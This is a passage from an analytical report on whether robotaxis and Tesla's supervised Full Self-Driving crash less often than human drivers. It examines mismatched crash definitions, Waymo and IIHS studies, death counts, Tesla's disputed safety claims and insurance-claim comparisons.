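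That ratio came from the Tesla fleet's sensors, through the automatic reporting that Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* describes. A human driver who touches a pole at walking pace is therefore counted in the estimate only if the sensors would register the touch as a collision. A robotaxi that does the same must appear in the SGO files because it hit an object. The human figure also averages over all roads, including motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets.

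Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles is 17.5 per million. Dividing that by different human rates gives the following ratios.

| Human rate used | Miles per event | Events per million miles | Tesla's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported collisions, as in the eightfold claim | 500,000 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Tesla's estimate of minor collisions, as in the fourfold claim | 229,000 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Police-reported crashed vehicles, surface streets | 244,000 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
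| Any damage or injury, if police miss 60% of damage-only crashes | 112,000 | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| Any damage or injury, if they miss 84% | 51,000 | 19.8 | 0.9 |

The last two rows come closest to what the SGO covers, but only one of them shows the robotaxis doing worse than human drivers. Both are national averages, and Austin may differ. They may also slightly favor Tesla, because the service started after the SGO's damage threshold took effect. Tesla's 14 crashes would therefore leave out bumps from other drivers that caused damage below the threshold, while the human estimates include at least some crashes of that kind.

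Tesla's own rate is also uncertain. With only 14 crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 29 per million miles even if the mileage is correct, and the mileage is an estimate. TechSpot put the distance up to November 2025 at 500,000 miles, while Gioino put it at 700,000. Both Fortune articles used paid miles, but the crash files also cover unpaid driving, since EVwire's summaries of them include a crash with no passenger in the car. If a third of the driving was unpaid, the true distance would be 1.2 million miles and the rate would fall to 11.7. However, every car in these crashes had a safety monitor aboard, who may have prevented others, so the rate describes the software with a human backup.

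The crash descriptions help, but Tesla withheld them from the public as confidential business information until May 2026. Electrek reported that Tesla then refiled its reports with the descriptions public. By then there were 17 crashes. Digital Today found that in several of them, another driver hit the back of a Tesla stopped at a red light or stop sign. In another, a pedicab brushed a stopped car's mirror. The five crashes that prompted the February articles included reversing into objects at 1 and 2 mph, but also driving straight into a fixed object at 17 mph.

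A low-speed crash can still injure someone. Tesla first reported that a 2 mph turn into an SUV had caused only property damage, then updated the report to say that someone had gone to hospital. A robotaxi rear-ended at a red light is often blameless, but not always. Human crash records also include many blameless drivers, so removing such cases only from Tesla's data would create a new mismatch. It would be better to compare police-reported crashes on both sides, as Kusano and colleagues did for Waymo.

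### Harms that are not crashes

Even a perfect crash comparison would miss some of the trouble that driverless cars cause. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a pattern, over several months, of driverless cars entering active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. Some failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance by two minutes, the patient may be worse off, but there has been no impact and the SGO requires no report. Federal investigators are also looking into Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, according to Grzelewski. Those manoeuvres put children at risk even if the car hits no one.

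Human drivers do these things too. NHTSA points out in its letter that people who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail, so evidence of human obstruction is more likely to be in citations and court files than in crash data. The letter includes neither a count for driverless cars nor a human rate to compare them with. A rate ratio would need both, along with some measure of exposure such as encounters with emergency vehicles, since most miles involve none. About six weeks earlier, NHTSA had declined to extend the SGO to near misses without physical contact, saying this would increase the reporting burden.

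## What do robotaxi results show when the crash definitions are matched?

When researchers count similar crashes on both sides, Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers. In the July 2026 study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below the human rate. Waymo reports rates of injury crashes and airbag crashes about 82% below the human rates. The size of the advantage depends on which crashes researchers decide to count, and there have been too few deaths to compare. The results apply only to Waymo.

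### Which crashes would a person have reported?

After removing duplicates and events that were not crashes, Teoh and colleagues had 736 crashes from all companies. They read the account of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They counted every crash that set off an airbag as reportable, but usually did not count a crash if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed any remaining disputes.

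The researchers answered "yes" for 80 of the 736 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups (22% of the total). The result depends heavily on this step. Driverless Waymos accounted for 372 of the crashes, and comparing all of those with human drivers' police-reported crashes would give a rate ratio of 1.83. Keeping only the 64 marked "yes" or "maybe" gives the published ratio of 0.32, and keeping only the 25 marked "yes" would give 0.12. For Waymo's crash rate to equal that of human drivers, about 203 of the 372 crashes would have to be reportable. That would mean the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 crashes, or 45% of the driverless Waymo crashes they rejected, which seems unlikely.

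Some federal reports record police involvement, which allows a partial check of the researchers' judgments. Police involvement was recorded in 16% of the crashes they judged not reportable, 42% of the uncertain cases and 68% of those they judged clearly reportable. They concluded that they had probably counted too many crashes. However, 16% of the rejected group is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, slightly more than the 159 they counted. If they undercounted Waymo's driverless crashes in the same proportion, the ratio would rise to 0.36.

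### Unreported human crashes

The researchers compared Waymo's crashes with the human crashes that police had recorded, without adjusting the human count for unreported crashes. They relied instead on the reasonable-person test, which is based on what people would do, regardless of what the law requires. The test should therefore remove from Waymo's count the same kinds of crash that are missing from the human count. Adding unreported crashes to the human count as well would have corrected for the same problem twice and made Waymo look too safe.

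This method works only if the imagined reasonable person reports crashes about as often as real drivers do. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that real drivers sometimes don't report reportable crashes because they want to avoid higher insurance premiums. The researchers therefore probably kept some Waymo crashes that two private drivers would have settled between themselves, especially among the crashes marked "maybe". If the human count were not corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's advantage would then look smaller than it is.

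### Why the cities differ

Waymo's advantage varied a lot between cities when the researchers counted all police-reportable crashes, but much less when they counted only those with an injury.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference, all crashes | Difference, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 81% lower |
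| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 77% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | no Waymo injury crashes |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. Waymo had two crashes there in about 555,000 miles, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

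Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller gap in San Francisco, and the injury data support this. Injury crashes made up 53% of the recorded human crashes there, against 29% in Phoenix, so the human total for San Francisco is probably missing many damage-only crashes, as in the earlier Waymo study. However, Waymo had only five injury crashes in San Francisco and seven in Phoenix, so chance could account for some of the pattern.

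The areas also differ, because Waymo drove mainly within the city of San Francisco, while the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Using the San Francisco County rate from the 7.1-million-mile study by Waymo's researchers, 5.86 per million miles, would increase the advantage from 35% to about 73%.

### Comparing types of crash

Jang compared the mix of crash types for driverless cars with the mix for human drivers, which does not require mileage data. The human crashes came from a federal sample of police reports for 2021 to 2024. This approach can include every company that files federal crash reports, but it cannot show who crashes more often, because a fleet that halved every type of crash would still have the same mix.

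A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the companies' accounts into the federal crash types. Jang then used two definitions of a reportable crash. One, a severity floor, required at least a suspected minor injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Under the other, a written version of the reasonable-person test, the model had to answer "no" unless the account gave evidence such as an injury, a police report or a car that couldn't be driven away.

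Jang accepted a difference only if it appeared under both definitions of which tows counted towards the floor. It also had to appear under two definitions of "driverless", because companies fill in the federal form differently. Waymo enters "none" for the driver and Cruise entered "remote", so a search for "none" finds 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

Two types of crash still made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driver crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, the driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times. These ranges use the broader definition of "driverless", and the figures were even lower under the narrower one.

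The single-vehicle result is the more reliable of the two. When Jang checked the model against coded fields in the reports, it had found every single-vehicle crash but wrongly included some others, so its errors made the difference look smaller. The fields identify turns across another vehicle's path less directly, but the model would have to miss more than half of those crashes for its errors to account for the whole difference. As a cruder check, Jang counted every left turn or U-turn involving another motor vehicle. These still made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers in the main comparison, but not after Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which driverless cars operate.

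The mileage-based results are consistent on single-vehicle crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of these crashes was 85% lower, a larger reduction than for crashes overall.

### Using struck cars in place of mileage

Jang also estimated how likely driverless cars are to run into the vehicle ahead, using a method called quasi-induced exposure. A driver waiting at a red light has little influence over who hits the car from behind, so the struck vehicles in rear-end crashes should be a fair sample of the traffic. If robotaxis make up 5% of the struck vehicles, they probably do about 5% of the driving. If they also make up only 1% of the striking vehicles, they run into others less often than their share of the driving would predict.

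The ratio compares how often a group of drivers rear-ended another car with how often it was rear-ended. For human drivers as a whole it is 1, because each two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car. For driverless cars, Jang found a ratio of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one strike for every eight times they were struck. Excluding Waymo gave a similar ratio of 0.14, but with a wider interval of 0 to 0.45.

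The method is misleading if a car's own behaviour makes other drivers more likely to hit it. Suppose a robotaxi brakes so abruptly that other drivers hit it twice as often. Its ratio would halve even if it was no better at avoiding the car in front. Jang looked for signs of this and found that driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact 52% of the time, against 65% for human-driven cars in the same position. This is not very reassuring, because a car that is hit while braking hard may still be moving.

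Waymo's mileage allows a better check. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, though this figure is imprecise because it rests on only two such Waymo crashes. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, with an interval that just includes no difference. Waymo's low ratio therefore does not seem to come from attracting rear-end crashes.

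### Tows, sensors and empty seats

A robotaxi may need a tow for a damaged sensor alone, so both studies treated robotaxi tows with caution. Teoh and colleagues considered why the robotaxi might have needed the tow. Under Jang's written test, a tow of the other party's car was enough to prove a serious crash, but the robotaxi needed separate evidence that it was undriveable.

Sensors also make robotaxis more expensive to repair. IIHS points out that a minor collision can damage a sensor and push a robotaxi's repair bill over a $1,000 reporting threshold, when the same collision would cost an ordinary car's owner much less. The damage threshold that regulators added in 2025 therefore brought the two definitions closer but did not make them equal. Comparisons that count tows or repair costs without adjusting for this will make robotaxis look worse than they are.

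Robotaxis look safer partly because they often have no passengers who could be injured. Of the 64 crashed Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' comparison, 31 had nobody inside. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving cars with passengers. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied cars' crashes, there would have been roughly 40% more injury crashes, and the injury rate ratio would have risen from 0.19 to about 0.26, still a large advantage for Waymo. This correction is rough because trips with and without passengers may differ in route, time and speed.

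### The companies' own accounts

Both studies relied on the operators' own accounts of crashes. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from June 2026, in which a speeding SUV hit a Waymo that had stopped at a red light. The account omits the street names and reports only that both vehicles "sustained damage", without describing it. It also reports that the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, which establishes that the crash was reportable. Without that detail, a reader would have to guess the crash's severity from the SUV's "high rate of speed".

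Jang found that the wording of crash accounts could cause the language model to misclassify crashes. Coded contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Its output tended to match the company's framing, so Jang used the coded data for the rear-end analysis. Jang also edited accounts in ways that should have made no difference, such as changing the operator's name, and the model's classification of whether the crash was reportable changed in about 18% of these tests.

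Omissions are harder to fix. In 46% of the crashes where a coded field named a police agency, the model judged the crash not reportable based on an account that never mentioned the police. Human readers face the same problem. Such omissions lower the number of robotaxi crashes counted as reportable, which favours the companies.

### Injuries and airbags

Waymo's researchers avoid some of this guesswork by counting outcomes that both kinds of record usually include. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analyzed 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They found that Waymo had significantly lower rates of injury crashes, airbag crashes and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than the human benchmarks. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of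 injury crashes was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference | Human rate corrected for unreported crashes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | No |
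| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | No |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo, or in the human driver's own vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower | No |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | Yes |

Airbag crashes are fairly easy to match because the car's electronics control whether the airbag deploys, and both police and federal records have a place to note it, whereas minor damage has no such marker. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph, and there is still no reliable figure for such light contact among human drivers.

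Police still miss some airbag crashes involving human drivers. Waymo does not correct for these because nobody has estimated how many there are, so its advantage probably looks slightly too small. It does correct for unreported injury crashes, using the federal estimate that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the human injury crash rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would be 74% lower instead of 82%.

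For serious injuries, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash only if an officer recorded a serious injury or a death, which is the same definition used for human drivers. If the report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the severity as unknown, so the latest count may be too low. The published figures imply about three such Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. A few late reports could change Waymo's count substantially, but it would take dozens to erase the difference.

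### Deaths

Deaths are the easiest outcome to define, but there are too few of them for a reliable comparison. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley. Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 64 million. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death, so Waymo seemed to do worse.

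The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* objected that the two figures measure different things. Waymo's figure counts its vehicles' involvements in fatal crashes, while the national figure counts deaths, and one death can involve several vehicles. The Argument estimated that human-driven vehicles travel 56 million miles per fatal-crash involvement. At that rate, they would have had 2.3 involvements over Waymo's distance, compared with Waymo's two. With numbers this small, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about a tenth to three times the human rate.

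Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon and a prominent critic of Waymo's claims, prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. The Argument quotes his total for Waymo as 0.47 deaths, or one death per 270 million miles. So the same two crashes make Waymo look somewhat worse than human drivers or more than three times as safe, depending on the unit.

Waymo played little part in either crash. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that in one, a Tesla going 98 mph hit cars waiting at a red light and pushed one of them into an empty Waymo. An occupant of the pushed car died. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed him. But leaving out these crashes would be unfair unless analysts also left out crashes in which human drivers happened to be in the way.

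According to Zipper, Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison of deaths would take around 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it has not yet driven enough. The Argument says that the large reductions in serious injuries and airbag crashes make a lower death rate very likely. That is a reasonable expectation, but robotaxi crashes could be deadlier in some way that the other measures miss. Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, suggested to Zipper that passengers might not wear their seat belts. In Teoh and colleagues' data, at least one person was unbelted in 5 of the 33 Waymos that had passengers.

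Counting serious injuries along with deaths gives larger numbers, but mismatched definitions become a problem again. *NEW STUDY*, Open Plans' July 2026 announcement of a report with Hunter College in New York, reported that Waymo's rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 1.5 times that of the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars. The same report found that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes of all kinds.

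City Journal traced the reversal to the data on professional drivers. The city's taxi regulator counts only "critical" injuries, which threaten life or are likely to cause lasting disability. As a result, the taxi and ride-hailing fleet had only 16 recorded crashes with a death or serious injury, 15 of them fatal. All vehicles in the city had 3,188 such crashes, 252 of them fatal. At that ratio, the professional drivers would have had about 190 crashes with a death or serious injury, and Waymo's rate would be about an eighth of theirs. Applying the citywide ratio to professional drivers is a crude assumption, and Waymo's rate came from just three crashes. Even without this adjustment, the report's own confidence intervals overlapped.

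### The remaining objections

The sceptics also question who controls the evidence. Liu told Zipper in January 2026 that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and did not have the raw data. Waymo pointed to the crash and location files on its website, and The Argument noted that outside journalists had checked them and occasionally found errors. The insurance institute's study, published six months later, partly addresses Liu's complaint because researchers from outside Waymo decided which crashes to count, though they still had to use Waymo's mileage figures.

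Liu also objected that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from the human data, but the roads still did not fully match. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by speed limit, nobody can say how much this difference affected the result.

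Koopman objects that because some robotaxis drive empty, their occupants should suffer only about a third as much harm as those of ordinary taxis. The airbag results answer this well because a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. His worry about software is harder to dismiss. He told Zipper that a bad update could make a safe fleet dangerous overnight, and that companies should "reset the odometer" after major changes. Waymo pools results across software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and it says it tests each release before using it. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but annual averages could hide a short-lived rise.

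Koopman expects it will take years to learn how robotaxis affect net safety at scale. Until then, he thinks people will judge them incident by incident, asking whether a human driver would have made the same mistake. A fleet that crashes far less often than human drivers could still fail that test by driving past stopped school buses.

More driving could also offset some of the benefit. Open Plans estimates that Waymo drives 1.71 miles for each mile with a passenger, against 1.49 for New York's ride-hailing cars, so its safety advantage is smaller per passenger mile than per mile driven. Waymo replies that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel its safety gains. But if its injury-crash rate is 82% lower, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

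## Why did Tesla's claimed tenfold safety advantage shrink to threefold?

Tesla claimed that its driver assistance was ten times safer than human driving. It got that figure by comparing crashes of its own cars in which an airbag deployed with crashes of other cars after which a vehicle needed a tow. When a researcher counted airbag crashes for both groups, the advantage fell to about threefold, and several other differences make that figure doubtful too.

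Tesla's claim is about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system for most kinds of road. Unlike the Austin robotaxis, cars with FSD belong to ordinary owners, who switch the system on and off as they like.

### Airbags on one side and tow trucks on the other

In an investigation published in May 2026, Reuters traced the claim to July 2025, when Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that FSD being "10x safer" would drive sales. The board's chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated it in November at the meeting where shareholders approved a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion. At the same meeting, Musk showed a chart with the figure "85% less crashes", roughly a sevenfold advantage. Tesla had calculated that figure with a method it had just revised.

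The tenfold figure meant that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot, an older and simpler system intended for motorways, travelled ten times as far between crashes as the average US vehicle. Tesla calculated the average from the federal sample of tow-away crashes that it also used for its estimate of minor collisions. Tesla says it chose this sample because the crashes are closest in severity to those its own cars record, while the larger federal sample of police-reported crashes consists mostly of damage-only cases. That is a fair reason to prefer the tow-away sample, but the sample also includes data on which crashes set off airbags, so Tesla could have counted only those.

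Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, calculated for Reuters that Teslas using driver assistance travelled about three times as far between airbag crashes as the average vehicle. Two other traffic-safety researchers checked his calculations and agreed.

The difference between tow-away and airbag crashes explains only part of the threefold error, since tow-aways outnumber airbag crashes by only 1.8 to 1 in the national figures from Scanlon and colleagues. The rest may come from which vehicles are counted in each crash. Tesla's US average includes every vehicle in a crash where any passenger vehicle needed a tow, even one that was driven away with a dent. The company generally counts a Tesla only if the car's own airbag or a similar restraint deploys. In Waymo's human benchmark, the number of vehicles in crashes where any vehicle's airbag deployed is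 about 1.5 times the number whose own airbag deployed. Multiplying 1.8 by 1.5 gives 2.7, close to the threefold error.

Tesla's November 2025 revision removed Autopilot from the figures but still compared airbag deployments with tow-aways. Dividing the new sevenfold claim by three leaves FSD with an advantage of a little over twofold.

### Why threefold is doubtful too

Benedetti told Reuters that his result does not show FSD to be three times safer than the average driver, because he had corrected only one of several flaws. Most of the others also favour Tesla.

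Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, while US vehicles average 12.8 years, according to S&P Global Mobility figures that Reuters cites. Newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, which prevent crashes whether or not FSD is on. So some of the advantage that Tesla attributes to FSD would appear in a comparison between any recent car and the average US car.

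Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting window is 30 seconds. Koopman quotes Tesla's explanation that five seconds allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control, but objects that surprised drivers can take much longer. If FSD drifts towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel, overcorrects and hits another car eight seconds later, Tesla would not count that as an FSD crash. The 30-second window, however, includes some crashes that the driver alone caused.

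Federal crash reports give a rough idea of how much the window matters. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, gives growth figures for the company's driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments that imply about 350 between January and September 2025. Tesla counted 322 major FSD crashes in North America over the same months, including only cars with its newest hardware. The two counts cover different vehicles and slightly different outcomes, but if Tesla's shorter window excluded many airbag crashes, the federal total would probably be much larger.

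Both counts could be missing the same crashes, though, because Tesla learns of most crashes through the car's data link, which a violent impact can destroy before it sends anything. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had never received data. Police would normally record such crashes, so they would appear in the human baseline but not in Tesla's count. They are probably a small share of all airbag crashes, but they matter much more to any claim about deaths. Tesla publishes no separate death rate for FSD, and says that an automatic crash report doesn't show whether anyone died.

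FSD also does more of its driving on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Including Autopilot made this bias worse, so dropping it improved the comparison. Tesla now publishes separate figures for motorways and other roads, but the federal sources don't divide their crashes and miles in a way that matches, so Tesla splits the US average using the pattern among its own manually driven cars. If Tesla owners' motorway driving differs from other people's, the two human baselines will be wrong even if the overall average is right.

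Drivers' choices about when to use FSD are harder to correct for. They can switch it off when a junction looks confusing, and Koopman cites reports that the system turns itself off in sun glare, which is dangerous for people too. The difficult stretch then counts as manual driving. Koopman estimated from Tesla's mileage and the number of equipped US cars that FSD had driven only about 2,200 miles per car, apparently over the cars' lifetimes. Not every equipped car has the feature activated, but the figure is low enough that owners could be using FSD mainly where driving is easy.

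At least one difference biases the comparison against Tesla. The federal sample includes only crashes that the police recorded, so the human rate is somewhat too low. Tesla lists this as a limitation, along with differences in reporting criteria and vehicle mix. It also cites federal estimates of unreported crashes, but these probably overstate the undercount for crashes serious enough to set off an airbag.

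### A driver supervising software

Even with perfect records, Tesla would be comparing people driving without FSD to people driving with it. Ten of the researchers who spoke to Reuters made this objection. Tesla's crash count would not include FSD errors that the driver corrected in time. Former Tesla employees who labelled video for training the system described clips in which FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks and the driver took over at the last second.

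Figures in Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, work out to 0.20 major crashes per million miles with FSD on in North America. This rate alone can't show how many crashes the software would cause if drivers didn't intervene. It could result from software that would cause 10 major crashes per million miles if drivers prevented 98% of them, or from software that would cause 0.4 if drivers prevented half.

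In the same document, Tesla similarly attributes the low crash rates partly to the driver's ability to take over and the system that monitors their attention, and argues that regulators should judge the whole arrangement. That is reasonable for approving a supervised product, but it means the results do little to support Musk's suggestion, at the November 2025 meeting, that drivers would soon be able to text while the car drove.

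### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla considers its own manually driven cars the best comparison and says the US average is only supporting evidence. Cars in both groups report crashes through the same sensors and software, so the mismatch between counting airbag deployments and counting tows disappears. If violent crashes destroy the data link equally often in both groups, the missing crashes don't change the ratio. The age gap between the cars also matters less, because the main comparison group has automatic emergency braking and Tesla's other active safety features.

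The results for North America from January to October 2025 were as follows.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD major crashes per million miles | Manual major crashes per million miles | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Main through roads | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector roads | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
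| Local access roads | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Across all roads, manually driven Teslas had about 2.5 times as many major crashes per mile as those using FSD. Part of this difference arises because FSD was used on a different mix of roads. If manually driven Teslas had covered the same distance on FSD's mix of roads at their own crash rates, they would have had about 750 major crashes, compared with 382 with FSD, an advantage of just under twofold. Koopman reached a similar figure, 1.8, from the motorway numbers in Tesla's November 2025 report.

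This comparison is much better evidence than the tenfold claim, and it rests on 382 FSD crashes, so chance is not the main worry. The five-second window could not easily explain the difference either, because about 350 of the crashes counted as manual driving would have to have happened between 5 and 30 seconds after the driver switched FSD off. That is nearly as many crashes as Tesla counted against FSD in total.

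Drivers' choices about when to use FSD could account for the remaining gap. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty within each type of road. If drivers tend to turn FSD on in daylight and light traffic, the gap could reflect conditions about half as risky as those for manual driving. Nobody outside Tesla has the data to test this. The FSD group also contains only cars with the newest hardware, whereas the manual group includes older ones, and owners who use FSD may drive differently from owners who don't.

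Tesla describes these results as "observational associations" and not as causal estimates. It is less careful in its explanation of the US average, where it calls the safety improvement "clear and undeniable".

Tesla also compares FSD with its earliest cars, which have no active safety features, as a stand-in for the ageing US fleet. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the February figures for miles between major crashes: about 855,000 for these old Teslas, 660,000 for the US average and 2.2 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The first two figures are similar but not directly comparable, because one counts mainly airbag crashes and the other counts tow-aways.

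Tripling the US figure, in line with Benedetti's correction, gives roughly 2 million miles per crash, almost the same as for manually driven Teslas with modern safety features. This is odd because newer cars ought to do better than the national average. Tesla owners may drive in riskier places, or Tesla may count some crashes in which another restraint deployed but no airbag did. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the US average is a weak baseline even after the correction.

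### Europe and the regulators

Tesla has used its figures to seek approval for FSD in Europe. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company presented its published statistics to the Swedish and Dutch authorities. Tesla then sent regulators a study of European driving, which seven traffic-safety researchers examined for Reuters. The study compared professional drivers employed by Tesla with ordinary owners, according to *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) in Claims Journal, which carried the Reuters story.

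The professional drivers had covered too few miles to measure a crash rate, so Tesla instead counted events such as hard braking, rapid acceleration, honking and failure to signal. The researchers considered honking and failure to signal poor indicators of danger. They said hard braking was a better one, but that its relation to crash rates was not well established. All seven researchers said the study gave no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

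*Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) has since reported actual crash counts from customers' driving. With FSD on, Teslas had 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres across five European countries between April and August 2026. Manually driven Teslas with active safety had 627 in 1,296 million kilometres, which gives FSD a 4.1-fold advantage. The advantage was about fivefold on motorways and less than threefold elsewhere. A larger share of FSD driving was again on motorways, so matching the road mix reduces the overall advantage to about 3.4-fold. Because FSD had only 12 crashes, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 6.5, and that range doesn't account for drivers' choices about when to use the system.

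NHTSA referred Reuters' questions about Tesla's safety claims to the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment and has brought no enforcement action against Tesla.

On 16 June 2026, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA, criticising the comparison of airbag deployments with tows, the age of the cars, the five-second window and the loss of data in severe crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated the claims or requested the underlying data, and why it let Tesla redact its crash reports. They also urged it to make companies disclose their mileage, which it had declined to do three weeks earlier, and asked for answers by 6 July. *US senators ask for review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' safety data* (Kirkham, 2026) reported that NHTSA had received the letter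 and was reviewing it. The agency does not appear to have published a reply.

Tesla's evidence for Europe is more detailed than its earlier safety reports, but its advertising has not become more cautious. By November 2026, according to Motorhead, Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The share of FSD miles driven off motorways had risen from 36% to 42% in a year, so FSD's overall crash rate could change even if the software drove as before.

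## Can insurance claims or identical recorders measure both kinds of driver alike?

Using insurance claims or in-car recorders avoids comparing a company's crash reports with police files, and Waymo does better than human drivers on both measures. But neither measures the two groups in exactly the same way. A claim depends on who was to blame and whether the other party asked for money, and the recorders in human-driven cars also picked up kerb strikes that did no damage.

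### Two studies of liability claims

A third-party liability claim is a request for compensation by someone who was hurt, or whose property was damaged, in a crash that another driver allegedly caused. Because that person makes the claim, it doesn't rely on the operator to decide what to report.

Di Lillo and colleagues, working with Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, have compared such claims twice. The first study, in 2023, covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix and counted only claims that had led to a payment or probably would. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) reports that Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, against 3.26 for private cars in the same zip codes. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's property-damage rate amounts to just three claims.

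The second study covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. According to Waymo (2024), the human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims per mile than human drivers and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Compared with people driving the latest generation of cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer. By these figures, people in the newest cars had roughly 14% fewer damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

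Waymo still had few claims. If the human rate stayed near 3.26, people would have had about 82 property-damage claims over the same distance and Waymo about 10. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 78% to 94%. The injury result must rest on even fewer claims.

Chen and Shladover objected that the first study relied on Swiss Re's estimate of how far its insured drivers travelled in a year, and that it pooled two very different cities. The mileage problem is probably minor, because the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of eight to cancel the later result. Pooling is more of a concern, because Waymo's results for minor crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco pointed in opposite directions when Kusano and colleagues separated them.

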